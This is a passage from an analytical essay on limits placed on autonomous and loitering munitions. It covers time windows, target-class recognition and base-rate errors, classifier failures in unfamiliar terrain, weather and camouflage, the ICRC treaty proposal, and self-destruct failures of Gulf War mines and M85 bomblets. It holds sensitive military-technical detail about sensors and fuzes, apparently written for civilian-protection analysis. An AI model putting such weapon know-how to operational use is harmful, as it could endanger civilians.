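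The link may also fail during a window. Whether the munition should then keep searching depends on why the commander thought the attack acceptable. If the staff judged that every possible strike in those ten minutes would be lawful without supervision, losing the link changes little. If they relied on an operator to call off the attack when a bus appeared, that safeguard is gone and the window should close at once. The planner needs to enter this choice before launch, because nobody can send it once the link is lost.

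Some munitions can already operate without a link, but they differ in how much they do alone. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target that an operator had selected, which leaves only the final approach unsupervised. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Such a munition may be out of contact for its entire search, in which case its users cannot change the time window they set at launch. Operators who expect to lose the link can set a longer window in advance, but any attack in the extra minutes would still rely on what they knew before losing contact.

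## The permitted class of targets

When the operator picks a radar type from a menu, the munition gets a stored description of the signal that type of radar transmits. Only this description and the receiver that compares it with incoming signals restrict the munition to the permitted class. Unlike an area check, a class check that works in one valley may fail in the next, because the next valley may contain things the designers never tested.

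### From a kind of object to a signal

To limit a munition to a class of targets, designers need a feature that a sensor can measure from a distance. For a radar, that feature is its signal. Each type of radar tends to use certain frequencies, pulse lengths, pulse spacings and beam sweep rates. Armed forces record these characteristics in a library, and a radar-hunting munition such as Harpy compares the signals it receives with the entries it carries. The library cannot include radars that nobody has recorded, and it becomes less reliable if crews can change their radar's signal through software or if a civilian radar transmits much like a military one.

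Ships and submarines make noise with their engines, propellers and the water they push aside. The sound depends on the size of the hull and the machinery, so it differs between classes of ship. A mine on the seabed can also measure the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The German navy laid the first acoustic mines in the Thames Estuary in October 1940. They could be set to respond to any passing ship's propeller or only to a large ship's. The narrower setting was a class limit, but it selected ships by loudness, so a large hospital ship could set off the mine as easily as a cruiser.

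To recognise targets on land, designers mostly use heat and shape. A running engine is warmer than the field around it. Metal reflects millimetre waves, very short radio waves, much more strongly than soil or grass, and the echoes also give a rough outline. An engineer can turn these measurements into a fixed rule, for example that the object must be metal, about as long and wide as a tank, and hot at one end. Engineers can instead train a classifier, a model whose rule is derived from thousands of labelled pictures.

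### CAPTOR, BONUS and SMArt 155

The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, in service from 1979 to 2001, was a deep-water mine that held a homing torpedo. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a submarine. The torpedo could reach about 7.3 km, so one mine covered up to 167 square kilometres of sea, ten times the area of the box in the running example. Such a large area was tolerable because very few civilians travel by submarine. Friendly and neutral submarines were a greater concern, and their surest protection was presumably an order to stay away from the minefield.

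The Franco-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that entered service in 2000. Each shell releases two submunitions over the target area. They spin as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground. BONUS compares infrared and laser measurements with stored target descriptions, while SMArt 155 combines infrared with millimetre-wave radar. If the readings match an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug through its roof.

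A BONUS submunition has only seconds to search a circle about 200 metres across, roughly one five-hundredth of the area of the 4 by 4 km box. The gunners aim at a place where somebody has reported armoured vehicles. The stored description therefore only has to distinguish a tank from the other objects in that circle, which may include a hedge or a burnt-out car. In a larger circle, the same description would have to reject many more kinds of object.

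A fixed target description can also cover more than the name of the class suggests. The American BLU-108, which works on a similar principle, has sensors that can detect tanks and missile launchers, but also parked aircraft and railway locomotives, and a lawyer would treat a locomotive very differently from a tank.

### What the sensor accepts and what the object is

A class limit restricts which signals the munition will act on. It fails when the munition accepts a signal from something outside the class, as Patriot batteries did in 2003 when they mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Better sensors and software can make such errors rarer.

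An attack can also be wrong even when the sensor identifies the target correctly. Friendly troops may have captured a tank of the correct model, its crew may be surrendering, or it may be a museum exhibit. Better tank recognition would not help in these cases. The commander would need to know the area well enough to rule them out, or to choose a class of target in which they seldom occur.

The ICRC argues that users must understand a weapon's sensors and target profile, not just the name of the target. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing whether anything besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. This suggests that a munition's manual should list the known lookalikes for each class of target, so that planners can check the area for them.

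### The number of other vehicles

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier accepts 95 per cent of the valid targets it examines and 2 per cent of everything else. That sounds fairly safe. The box contains five enemy armoured vehicles and 200 other vehicles. On average the classifier accepts 4.75 of the five and 4 of the 200, so about 46 per cent of the objects it accepts are wrong. If there are only ten other vehicles, it wrongly accepts 0.2 of them on average, and the wrong share falls to about 4 per cent. In general:

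*wrong share = fN ÷ (fN + dM)*

Here *f* is the false acceptance rate, *N* the number of other objects, *d* the share of valid targets that the classifier accepts, and *M* the number of valid targets.

| Other vehicles in the area | Wrongly accepted, on average | Share of accepted objects that are wrong | Chance of any false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 17% | 64% |
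| 200 | 4 | 46% | 98% |
| 1,250 | 25 | 84% | Nearly 100% |

A munition with one warhead attacks the first object it accepts. If it meets the 205 vehicles in random order, it has about a 43 per cent chance of attacking a wrong one, close to the average share in the table.

The last column matters most if the five targets have driven away. Any object the classifier accepts is then a wrong target, and if it examines all 200 other vehicles in the box, it will almost certainly accept at least one. The class limit therefore gives the least protection when the intelligence behind the launch is out of date.

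In the bottom row, the planner enlarges the box from 4 by 4 km to 10 by 10 km, with traffic equally dense throughout. The number of other vehicles rises from 200 to 1,250, while the number of targets stays at five. A planner might do this because the munition's navigation is poor, so a weakness in the area limit can also weaken the class limit.

A longer search also makes a false acceptance more likely, because more vehicles drive through the box and the munition may examine each one several times. If it looked at the same tractor ten times, and each look had an independent 2 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 18 per cent. Real errors are correlated, because whatever makes the tractor resemble a tank will probably still be there on the next pass, so the true figure is likely to lie between 2 and 18 per cent.

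To bring the wrong share down to 5 per cent among 200 other vehicles, the developers would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 2 to 0.125 per cent, or one vehicle in 800. They would need to test about 2,400 vehicles without a single error to show this with reasonable confidence, and the test vehicles would have to resemble the ones in the valley. A classifier that never mistakes a hatchback for a tank may often mistake a combine harvester for one, so a rate measured in a city car park is weak evidence of the rate on farmland at harvest time.

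It therefore makes little sense to approve a class limit without considering where and for how long the munition will search. A classifier that could be acceptable for a five-minute search of a small, empty area could be reckless to use in a district that contains a market town.

### Unfamiliar places

The calculation assumed that the error rates stay the same wherever the munition goes, but recent tests of learned models suggest that these rates can change a great deal.

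The clearest example comes from radar pictures, which an aircraft can take at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a large set of these pictures, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, and identified the move from simple to complex conditions as a deeper challenge than the number of types. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on pictures from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network named the right type 96.8 per cent of the time on new pictures from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent of the time on pictures from a factory area, a city and woodland, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

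Shaya then looked for the reason and found that the network had learned which patches of ground went with which vehicles. When training and test pictures came from the same mixture of scenes, it still identified the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time after Shaya had blanked the vehicle out of every picture. On an older set of pictures of military vehicles, for which researchers have long reported accuracy near 99 per cent, the network scored 73.3 per cent without seeing a vehicle. In unfamiliar scenes the background reduced the network's accuracy, which rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent when Shaya showed it only the vehicle. Using a model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar pictures did not solve the problem.

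Gaps in a library can also cause confident mistakes. In another of Shaya's tests, 30 vehicle types had reference pictures from two viewing angles, but ten others had them from only one. At the missing angle, 45 degrees away, the network identified those ten correctly 9 per cent of the time and labelled them as one of the other 30 types 89.5 per cent of the time. It identified the 30 types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so a user might think it was working reasonably well. The test had no option to answer "unknown", but a munition needs one so that it does not label a lorry that is missing from its library as something that is in it.

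Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with that of the nearest reference pictures for each target type, and passing the case to a human analyst if the gap is large. A munition with no link to an analyst could abort the attack instead. This would be a fixed rule based on a number the munition usually has, so engineers could build it as an interlock outside the learned model.

Infrared cameras have a similar problem. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles, but not classify them, on three sets of drone images and tested it on two others. They measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a model finds more of the objects, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

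| Test pictures | Trained on other places only | After adding real infrared pictures from the new place |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 63.3 | – |
| New place, similar view | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| New place, much lower flight | 25.6 | 52.3 |

Much of the loss can therefore be recovered if someone has already taken and labelled infrared pictures of the new place. When Eker and colleagues had only colour pictures, they turned them into artificial infrared ones. These, together with some greyscale copies, raised the two scores to 62.4 and about 42. An army with a week to prepare could perhaps do something similar for a particular valley, but one that has just moved to a new front might have to use the model it brought.

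Public models also scored poorly on military pictures taken from the air. European researchers filmed tanks, other military vehicles, cars and people in France and Norway, and kept the pictures private so that no public model could have trained on them. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 of the frames. The detectors only had to label objects as "vehicle" or "person". On aerial frames, the best reached an average precision of 27.1 out of 100, after extra training on civilian drone pictures. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

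Some of these errors would not matter in an attack. Liezenga and colleagues found that a model sometimes lost marks because its box around a tank left out the gun barrel. Developers of real munitions have secret pictures to train on, and probably do better. The results are evidence against expecting a public model to work as it is, which a small force in a hurry might do. A larger model alone may not be enough, since *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes that even large general-purpose models perform worse on data unlike their training data.

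Conditions can differ enough within one war to change a classifier's accuracy. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third, so the average would describe none of them well. They explain that testing cannot establish how accurate a classifier will be in use, because the possible pictures are practically unlimited, testers see only a sample, and they may not know what data a third party's model was trained on. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be too unpredictable to use lawfully.

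### Camouflage, decoys, weather and darkness

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its average precision was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and nets reduced precision more than special coatings and covers designed to work against several kinds of sensor, because they broke up the vehicle's outline. The team then used an image-editing model to add artificial branches and nets to some of the training photographs, which raised average precision on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones.

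The photographs were taken close up from the ground, so they show little about how well a munition would perform from the air. The detector's errors are still informative. It mostly found the vehicles easily but had difficulty telling similar types apart. The seven types in the camouflage test included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which may well be on opposite sides. A munition that found every tank but confused these two could kill its own side's crews.

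Published tests with decoys seem to be rare. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) comes close to one. It has 3,726 sets of pictures, with metal and plastic versions of tanks and missile vehicles in separate categories. A model has to learn more than a vehicle's shape to tell the two versions apart. Attacking a decoy mostly wastes a munition, but it can also kill people if the enemy has put the decoy next to a house.

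The pattern in which weather hides a vehicle affects recognition more than the amount it hides. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with artificial bars, rain and snow. One model lost 22 percentage points of accuracy when bars hid 80 per cent of the picture, and 60 points when streaks of rain hid the same amount. Rain lowered accuracy more because its thousands of small marks disturb every part of the picture, while bars leave whole wheels and turrets visible.

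They also found that extra training can improve accuracy in good conditions but barely improve it in bad ones. Training only the final stage of a model on their vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. Their measure of robustness to snow, the average accuracy over all amounts of snow as a share of clear-weather accuracy, fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying the two gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before training and 32 per cent after. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather results would overestimate the improvement in snow.

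For *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), Shuvo, Panth and colleagues made artificial thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of drone pictures of military objects, to test detectors in conditions that the originals lacked. Such tests are cheap, but artificial thermal pictures are weak evidence about real heat sensors because, as Eker and colleagues point out, a colour picture does not show which engines are warm.

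For a munition, it also matters whether bad conditions cause missed targets or false acceptances. The attacker loses an opportunity when the munition fails to recognise a target, but a false acceptance can kill a bystander. According to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), dense fog in drone pictures blurs targets and makes background structures easier to mistake for them, which leads to false detections. Darkness caused misses in *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that looks for lost people from the air. Three detectors found at most 11 per cent fewer people in rain, but found nobody in low light. Such misses are bad in a rescue, and would be just as bad in a munition that used such a detector to call off an attack when somebody was standing near the target.

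None of these studies measures the two rates in the base-rate example, because most of them test whether a model can find objects or tell types apart, not whether it correctly accepts or rejects a target. They do show that a rate measured in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose that fog and netting cut the share of valid targets accepted from 95 to 60 per cent and raised the share of other vehicles accepted from 2 to 10 per cent. The share of accepted targets that were not valid would then rise from 4 to 25 per cent with ten other vehicles in the box, and from 46 to 87 per cent with 200.

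### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC proposes a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

The proposal builds on the legal definition of a military objective. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars contribute by their nature. A hill may qualify because of its location, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it.

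One argument for the restriction is that a tank's status as a military target is more stable than that of a bus that sometimes carries soldiers. The other is that military objects are easier to recognise. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger such a weapon. CAPTOR fits this reasoning well.

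The second argument is weaker on land. A tank looks different from a car, but a 2 per cent false acceptance rate among 200 farm and road vehicles produces four mistakes whether the permitted class is tanks or lorries. The restriction removes many cases in which the sensor identifies the target correctly but the target's status has changed. It reduces false acceptances only to the extent that tanks are easier to tell apart from everything else.

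The case for excluding people is that their legal protection can depend on intent, which is hard to infer from sensor data. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states take a white flag to mean surrender, others only a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it may look much the same to a sensor. A civilian's protection can also depend on motive. One who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps legal protection, while one who does so to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts. The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent, because states that joined the 1997 treaty banned mines that a person sets off, but not mines meant for vehicles.

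Excluding people as targets does not keep them from being killed, because a tank normally has a crew and a farmer may be walking past it. If the crew has decided to surrender, the tank is still a military object by nature, so the proposal protects them only through short time windows and a person who can call off the attack.

### Targets that depend on context

A commander could object that the restriction excludes much of what an army may lawfully attack. Soldiers travel in ordinary lorries and pick-ups, put headquarters in houses, and share bridges and power lines with civilians. Many of these are dual-use objects, meaning those used by both soldiers and civilians. Others are recognisable as targets only from context, for example a van that stops in the same wood every night shortly before drones take off. A weapon limited to tanks would be little use against an enemy that has few of them.

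Even the boundary of "military by nature" is not very sharp. The older set of military vehicles that Shaya used has ten types, including the D7, a bulldozer, and the ZIL-131, a Soviet lorry in wide use by the army that also did civilian work. Engineers have trained recognition software on these two alongside the T-72 tank for more than 25 years. A treaty would need a list, or at least a test, to settle such cases before anyone put them in a target library.

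The reply is correct about the law, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. Under the proposal, a commander could still have the van or the headquarters attacked with a piloted drone, a guided missile or artillery, as long as a person selected the target. That person could use the context that makes them lawful targets. The commander would lose the ability to send a munition to find such targets by itself. This loss is largest where jamming cuts the radio link, because a piloted drone may then be useless and an autonomous one may be the only option. But without a link, nobody can send the munition new information, such as that a van at the edge of the wood belongs to a forester.

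## How munitions disarm themselves, and how often that has failed

If the radar hunter finds no radar of the right type in its half hour, it has stayed within all its limits but is still carrying a live charge over farmland. A self-disarming mechanism has to make that charge safe. The field evidence on these mechanisms is fairly good, because armed forces have scattered hundreds of thousands of mines and artillery bomblets fitted with them, and clearance teams have later counted the failures.

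### Three ways to make a munition harmless

The usual definitions of self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation come from *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, better known as Amended Protocol II. It is the mine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons.

A self-destruction mechanism typically uses a timer to set off the munition's own charge, though it could also act when the munition leaves a permitted area or its battery voltage falls. If it works, it leaves fragments and perhaps a small crater. The explosion can hurt anyone nearby, and its timing may be imprecise. US scatterable mines explode at between 80 and 100 per cent of their set time, according to an Army manual quoted in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), so a mine set for four hours may go off after as little as three hours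 and 12 minutes.

A self-neutralization mechanism, which a timer can trigger, can for example block the path between the fuze and the main charge. The munition doesn't explode, but all of it, including the explosive, stays on the ground, and a passer-by can't tell from the outside whether the mechanism worked.

Self-deactivation, usually through a dead battery, also leaves the whole charge behind. Its advantage is that no mechanism has to trigger it. A mine that relies on a timer can stay live if the timer breaks, but a battery that fails early only disables the mine sooner. Self-deactivation is reliable in this way only if every means of setting off the mine depends on the part that runs out. Amended Protocol II therefore bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device that can still work after the mine has deactivated. Such a device explodes the mine when someone tampers with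 it.

The Hague rules of 1907 required only that a mine become harmless, and left the method to the maker.

### When a flying munition runs out of time

A mine stays where it landed, but a flying munition also has to come down somewhere. Its designer has roughly four choices.

| Choice | What still has to work | What it leaves | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explode in the air | Firing circuit and height measurement | Fragments and wreckage | People underneath, if it is too low |
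| Crash unarmed | The device that makes the fuze safe | A whole charge, perhaps in an unknown place | Whoever finds it |
| Fly to a disposal point | Navigation and enough power | A crater or a charge in a known place | Anyone who has wandered onto the site |
| Return | Navigation, enough power and a safe fuze | A munition that may be reusable | The crew that recovers it |

As an example with invented figures, suppose 50 people per square kilometre are outdoors below a munition whose warhead is dangerous out to 50 metres. If the munition explodes on hitting the ground at a random spot, it endangers an average of 0.4 people. If it crashes unarmed and endangers only about 20 square metres, the average falls to 0.001. If it explodes 300 metres up, nobody on the ground is within 50 metres of the warhead, but pieces of the munition still fall to the ground.

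By this measure an unarmed crash is nearly as safe as an explosion high in the air, and far safer than an explosion on the ground. But the crash leaves a wreck that a child or a farmer may find later, and an unarmed munition can still explode. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, describes a test in which unarmed duds (munitions that had failed to explode) were put in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling and transport. The test included duds of the M85, a small Israeli artillery bomblet, and 19.4 per cent of those exploded. A loitering munition may have a quite different fuze, so this percentage cannot be applied to it, but it would be unwise to leave an unarmed one where it fell.

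If the munition flies to a disposal point, nobody has to search for the wreck, but the planner has to set aside battery power for the flight. If the radar hunter flies at 40 metres per second and its battery lasts ten minutes beyond the end of the window, the point can be at most 24 km away, and less against the wind. Someone also has to keep the site empty. Returning to the crew needs the same reserve, and brings back an explosive charge whose fuze may have armed while the munition was searching for a target.

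Both choices depend on navigation, so neither suits a munition that has stopped because it can no longer determine its position. Such a munition would have to explode at a safe height or come down unarmed wherever it is. If the explosion fails, it may fall with its fuze armed, so it would also need a fuze that stops working when its battery runs out. The ICRC wants a treaty to require deactivation or, "where necessary", self-destruction or self-neutralization.

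There seem to be no published failure rates for these choices in flight. The best evidence comes from munitions that had landed or were about to land when they should have disarmed.

### The 1996 standard for mines

Amended Protocol II requires that anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to other anti-personnel mines unless soldiers mark, fence and watch the minefield and clear it before they abandon the area.

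The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. They need self-destruction or self-neutralization, and a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". The protocol sets no maximum failure rate or time limit in days for them. They should stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines that all activate and only just meet the standard.

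| Days after laying | Mines still intact | Mines that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 100 | Up to 100 |
| 120 | 100 | 1 |

The protocol does not limit how many mines may still work between day 30 and day 120, so all 100 could be live for those three months. After that, someone who steps on one of the 100 has a one in 100 chance of stepping on the working one. This is much less dangerous than 1,000 old-fashioned mines, which may stay active for years.

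It does much less for the people who have to clear the field. They can't see which mines still work, so they have to treat all 100 as live. If each contains half a kilogram of explosive, 50 kg remains on the ground, and heat, a fire or a plough may still set off a charge whose fuze is dead. The protocol requires governments to clear minefields after the fighting whether or not the mines have self-destructed.

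The percentages cover only "activated" mines. A mine that lands badly and never arms is not counted, though it is just as much of an obstacle in a field. If 50 of the 1,000 never armed, they would be on top of the failures the standard allows.

None of this binds the users of loitering munitions, because the protocol defines a mine as something placed on or near the ground that a person or vehicle sets off, but it is still a useful standard for judging them. A buyer of 1,000 loitering munitions could reasonably ask how many will remain intact, and how many will remain live, after they fail to find a target.

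### Why the 120-day figure needs two mechanisms

If self-destruction fails in one mine out of ten, and nothing else disables the mines, 100 of the 1,000 will keep working. To get from 100 down to one, self-deactivation has to succeed in 99 of those 100:

*share still working = share that fails to self-destruct × share of those that also fail to deactivate = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001*

Two mediocre mechanisms can therefore be as reliable together as one very good one. As with the safety features of a fuze, this requires that they fail independently. Suppose that self-deactivation fails in 1 per cent of all mines, but that half of those failures come from a fault that also stops self-destruction. That fault alone leaves five working mines in every 1,000, and chance combinations of other faults raise the average to about 5.5. This is more than five times the number the standard allows, even though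 each mechanism's own failure rate is unchanged.

A shared fault is dangerous when it disables both safety mechanisms while the fuze can still set off the charge. Not every shared part creates this danger. For example, an electronic timer and the mine's fuze may both run on the same battery. If the battery dies early, the timer can't destroy the mine, but the fuze can't fire it either, so more mines stay intact without any increase in the number that still work.

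The protocol requires mines to be "designed and constructed" to meet the figures, a duty that concerns design more than results. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, a tester would have to test about 3,000 mines and find none still working. The result would apply only to the kind of ground where the mines had lain.

### The cluster munitions exemption

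The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions but exempts a small group that search for individual targets. The *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, 2009) includes the convention's full text.

A munition qualifies for this exemption only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kg, be designed to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The usual examples are BONUS and SMArt 155, artillery shells that each release two sensor-fuzed submunitions.

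The convention sets no maximum failure rate for these weapons and limits duds mainly by limiting the number of submunitions. A BONUS shell can leave at most two duds. One launcher load of American M26 rockets contains 7,728 bomblets, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would leave 77. The M85 meets none of the exemption's conditions. It comes 49 to a shell, weighs about 300 grams, can't search for a target, and relies on a burning delay instead of electronics.

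### The Gulf War mines in Kuwait

US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. All but 864 were Gator mines, which aircraft scattered in mixed loads of anti-tank and anti-personnel types. The services set their mines to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Any that failed to do so should have deactivated when their batteries ran out, within 120 days. The Defense Department put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent and that of self-deactivation at more than 99.999 per cent.

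If one mine in 10,000 had failed to self-destruct, about 12 would have remained in the whole theatre of war. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait, reported finding 1,977.

GAO took this count from a report that CMS wrote for the US Army. The company had employed more than 500 people in Kuwait, about 150 of them retired US military bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid for cleared ground, not for each item found, so the company had no obvious reason to inflate the number. The Defense Department's own project manager for mines had visited the operation and thought its techniques and records were thorough and accurate.

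The Department of Defense nevertheless rejected the data in its reply to GAO's draft. It argued that the company, CMS, had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. CMS had listed 746 duds of the RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432 in the whole war. The department also complained that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance and hinted that US mines had caused American casualties, for which there was no evidence.

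GAO could not resolve the RAAM discrepancy, but the main finding doesn't depend on it. Even without the artillery mines, CMS reported 1,046 Gator duds in a single sector. That is 0.9 per cent of the 116,770 Gators that aircraft had dropped, or about 90 times the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000. Even if US forces used many thousands more mines than they reported, as some defence experts suggested they might have, the claimed rate would not explain this many duds. US forces would have needed to drop more than 10 million Gators to get 1,046 duds at that rate, and they had taken only 2.2 million mines of every kind to the region.

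GAO added that the department had supplied no better count, and that a defence study of the cost of reducing dud rates had used the same CMS figures.

The result should have been less surprising, given the Army's own manual. The 1998 manual said that no mines should remain after the self-destruct time, but its next sentence said that 2 to 5 per cent fail to self-destruct as intended. At that rate, the Gulf War mines would have left between 2,350 and 5,900 duds.

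### What the 99.99 per cent counted

The claim had some basis. According to the Pentagon's mine office, testers had laid almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and none had remained live. With no failures among that many mines, the true failure rate under those conditions is very probably below one in 20,000.

But a finding of "no live mines" does not rule out intact mines on the sand that never armed or whose batteries had died. In separate Gator tests, 3 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. Seven of 58 dispensers also failed. Unarmed mines alone could therefore account for all the Gator duds in the Kuwaiti sector.

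If that is what happened, the 99.99 per cent figure may have been roughly right about armed mines but badly misleading about what would remain on the ground. It probably isn't the whole explanation. In one test of the Volcano, a dispenser that scatters mines from a vehicle or helicopter, 66 of 564 mines failed. Twenty-four were duds that had not armed, and one was a dud that could have exploded. The sample is small, but 1 in 564 is far higher than the 1 in 10,000 that 99.99 per cent implies. An Army study in 2000 gave dud rates of over 7 and over 10 per cent for two versions of RAAM.

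Field conditions add other failures. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. RAAM and the artillery-fired anti-personnel mine ADAM do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds. In Kuwait, wind repeatedly buried surface mines and uncovered others. CMS staff told GAO that, more than a year after the war, they had seen what they believed were Gator duds explode with nothing near them, perhaps because of the heat. A dead battery does not prevent such explosions, so these accounts are compatible with the high figure for self-deactivation, but they are a good reason not to assume that a deactivated mine is safe to pick up.

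A self-destruct time also helps only people who know it. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army review after the war, and ground units drove through minefields they did not know about. Amended Protocol II now requires armed forces to record where they scatter mines and when the mines should destroy themselves. Even with that information, US bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, about one and a half times the longest self-destruct setting of 15 days.

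### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 seemed to offer a clearer test of self-destruction, because many governments regarded it as the best bomblet of its kind. An artillery shell releases 49 of them in the air, and each should explode on impact. If one does not, a delay element that starts burning when the bomblet arms should set it off a few seconds later. Its maker, Israel Military Industries, and several armies that stocked it put the failure rate below 1 per cent. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 per cent.

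Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in the 2006 war. In *M85* (2007), King, a bomb-disposal specialist, Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist, and Østern, an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, tried to measure how many had failed. Israel had not released its firing records, so they relied on evidence from clearance teams, who searched on and below the surface, collected the duds, and counted the empty shells and their base parts. Each shell had carried 49 bomblets, so the shell count gave the total number of bomblets. Three sites had clear enough evidence to calculate a failure rate.

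| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Altogether, 42 of at most 392 bomblets had failed, or about 11 per cent, whereas the claimed rate would have produced at most four duds.

Teams knew about the three sites because somebody had reported unexploded bomblets, so the sample leaves out places where every M85 worked. The average failure rate for Lebanon could be lower than 11 per cent. Another clearance organisation estimated 1.5 to 3 per cent at a site it had searched only briefly, and expected to find more duds. In *Lebanon*, an Inter Press Service news story, Chris Clark, who managed the UN's mine-clearance programme there, put the average at 6 per cent or more. But this selection can't easily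 explain 17 duds from three shells, when a rate of 1 per cent would produce one or two.

The method was lenient in another respect. King and colleagues left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because those failures are little guide to the bomblet's own reliability. At Bafliyah, three such shells had produced 43 more duds, which brought the share of bomblets that had failed at that site to a quarter. Residents have to deal with all 49 duds, whatever caused them. In April 2007 a buried M85 killed a woman working in her garden in the village of Aynata.

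### A back-up that depended on the main fuze

The M85 bomblet had a self-destruct mechanism as a back-up to its impact fuze, but two kinds of fault could disable both. The mechanism could start only after the bomblet had armed, so anything that interrupted arming disabled it along with the fuze. The two also shared a detonator, so a defective detonator stopped both.

Many of the duds in Lebanon showed damage from being pushed out of the spinning shell, from collisions or from the explosions of neighbouring bomblets. About half had never fully armed, so their self-destruct mechanisms could not work. In the other half, the mechanism could have worked but failed. With a failure rate of 11 per cent, even a flawless self-destruct mechanism would have left more than 5 per cent of the bomblets unexploded.

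Tests had barely examined the M85's self-destruct mechanism. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85 bomblets on its range at Hjerkinn and found 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11 per cent. The ground was flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze so well that the back-up self-destruct mechanism was tested only 35 times. It exploded 26 bomblets (74 per cent) and failed on nine that had armed. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been only slightly higher, at 1.38 per cent.

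To show that the mechanism fails less than 1 per cent of the time, testers would need about 300 cases in which the impact fuze failed and the mechanism worked every time. At the Norwegian rate, that would take some 80,000 bomblets. Disabling the impact fuze in a few hundred bomblets would be much cheaper. Similarly, if nearly every test flight of a loitering munition ends at a target, the tests will show very little about what the munition does when it finds none.

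### Why the field was worse than the range

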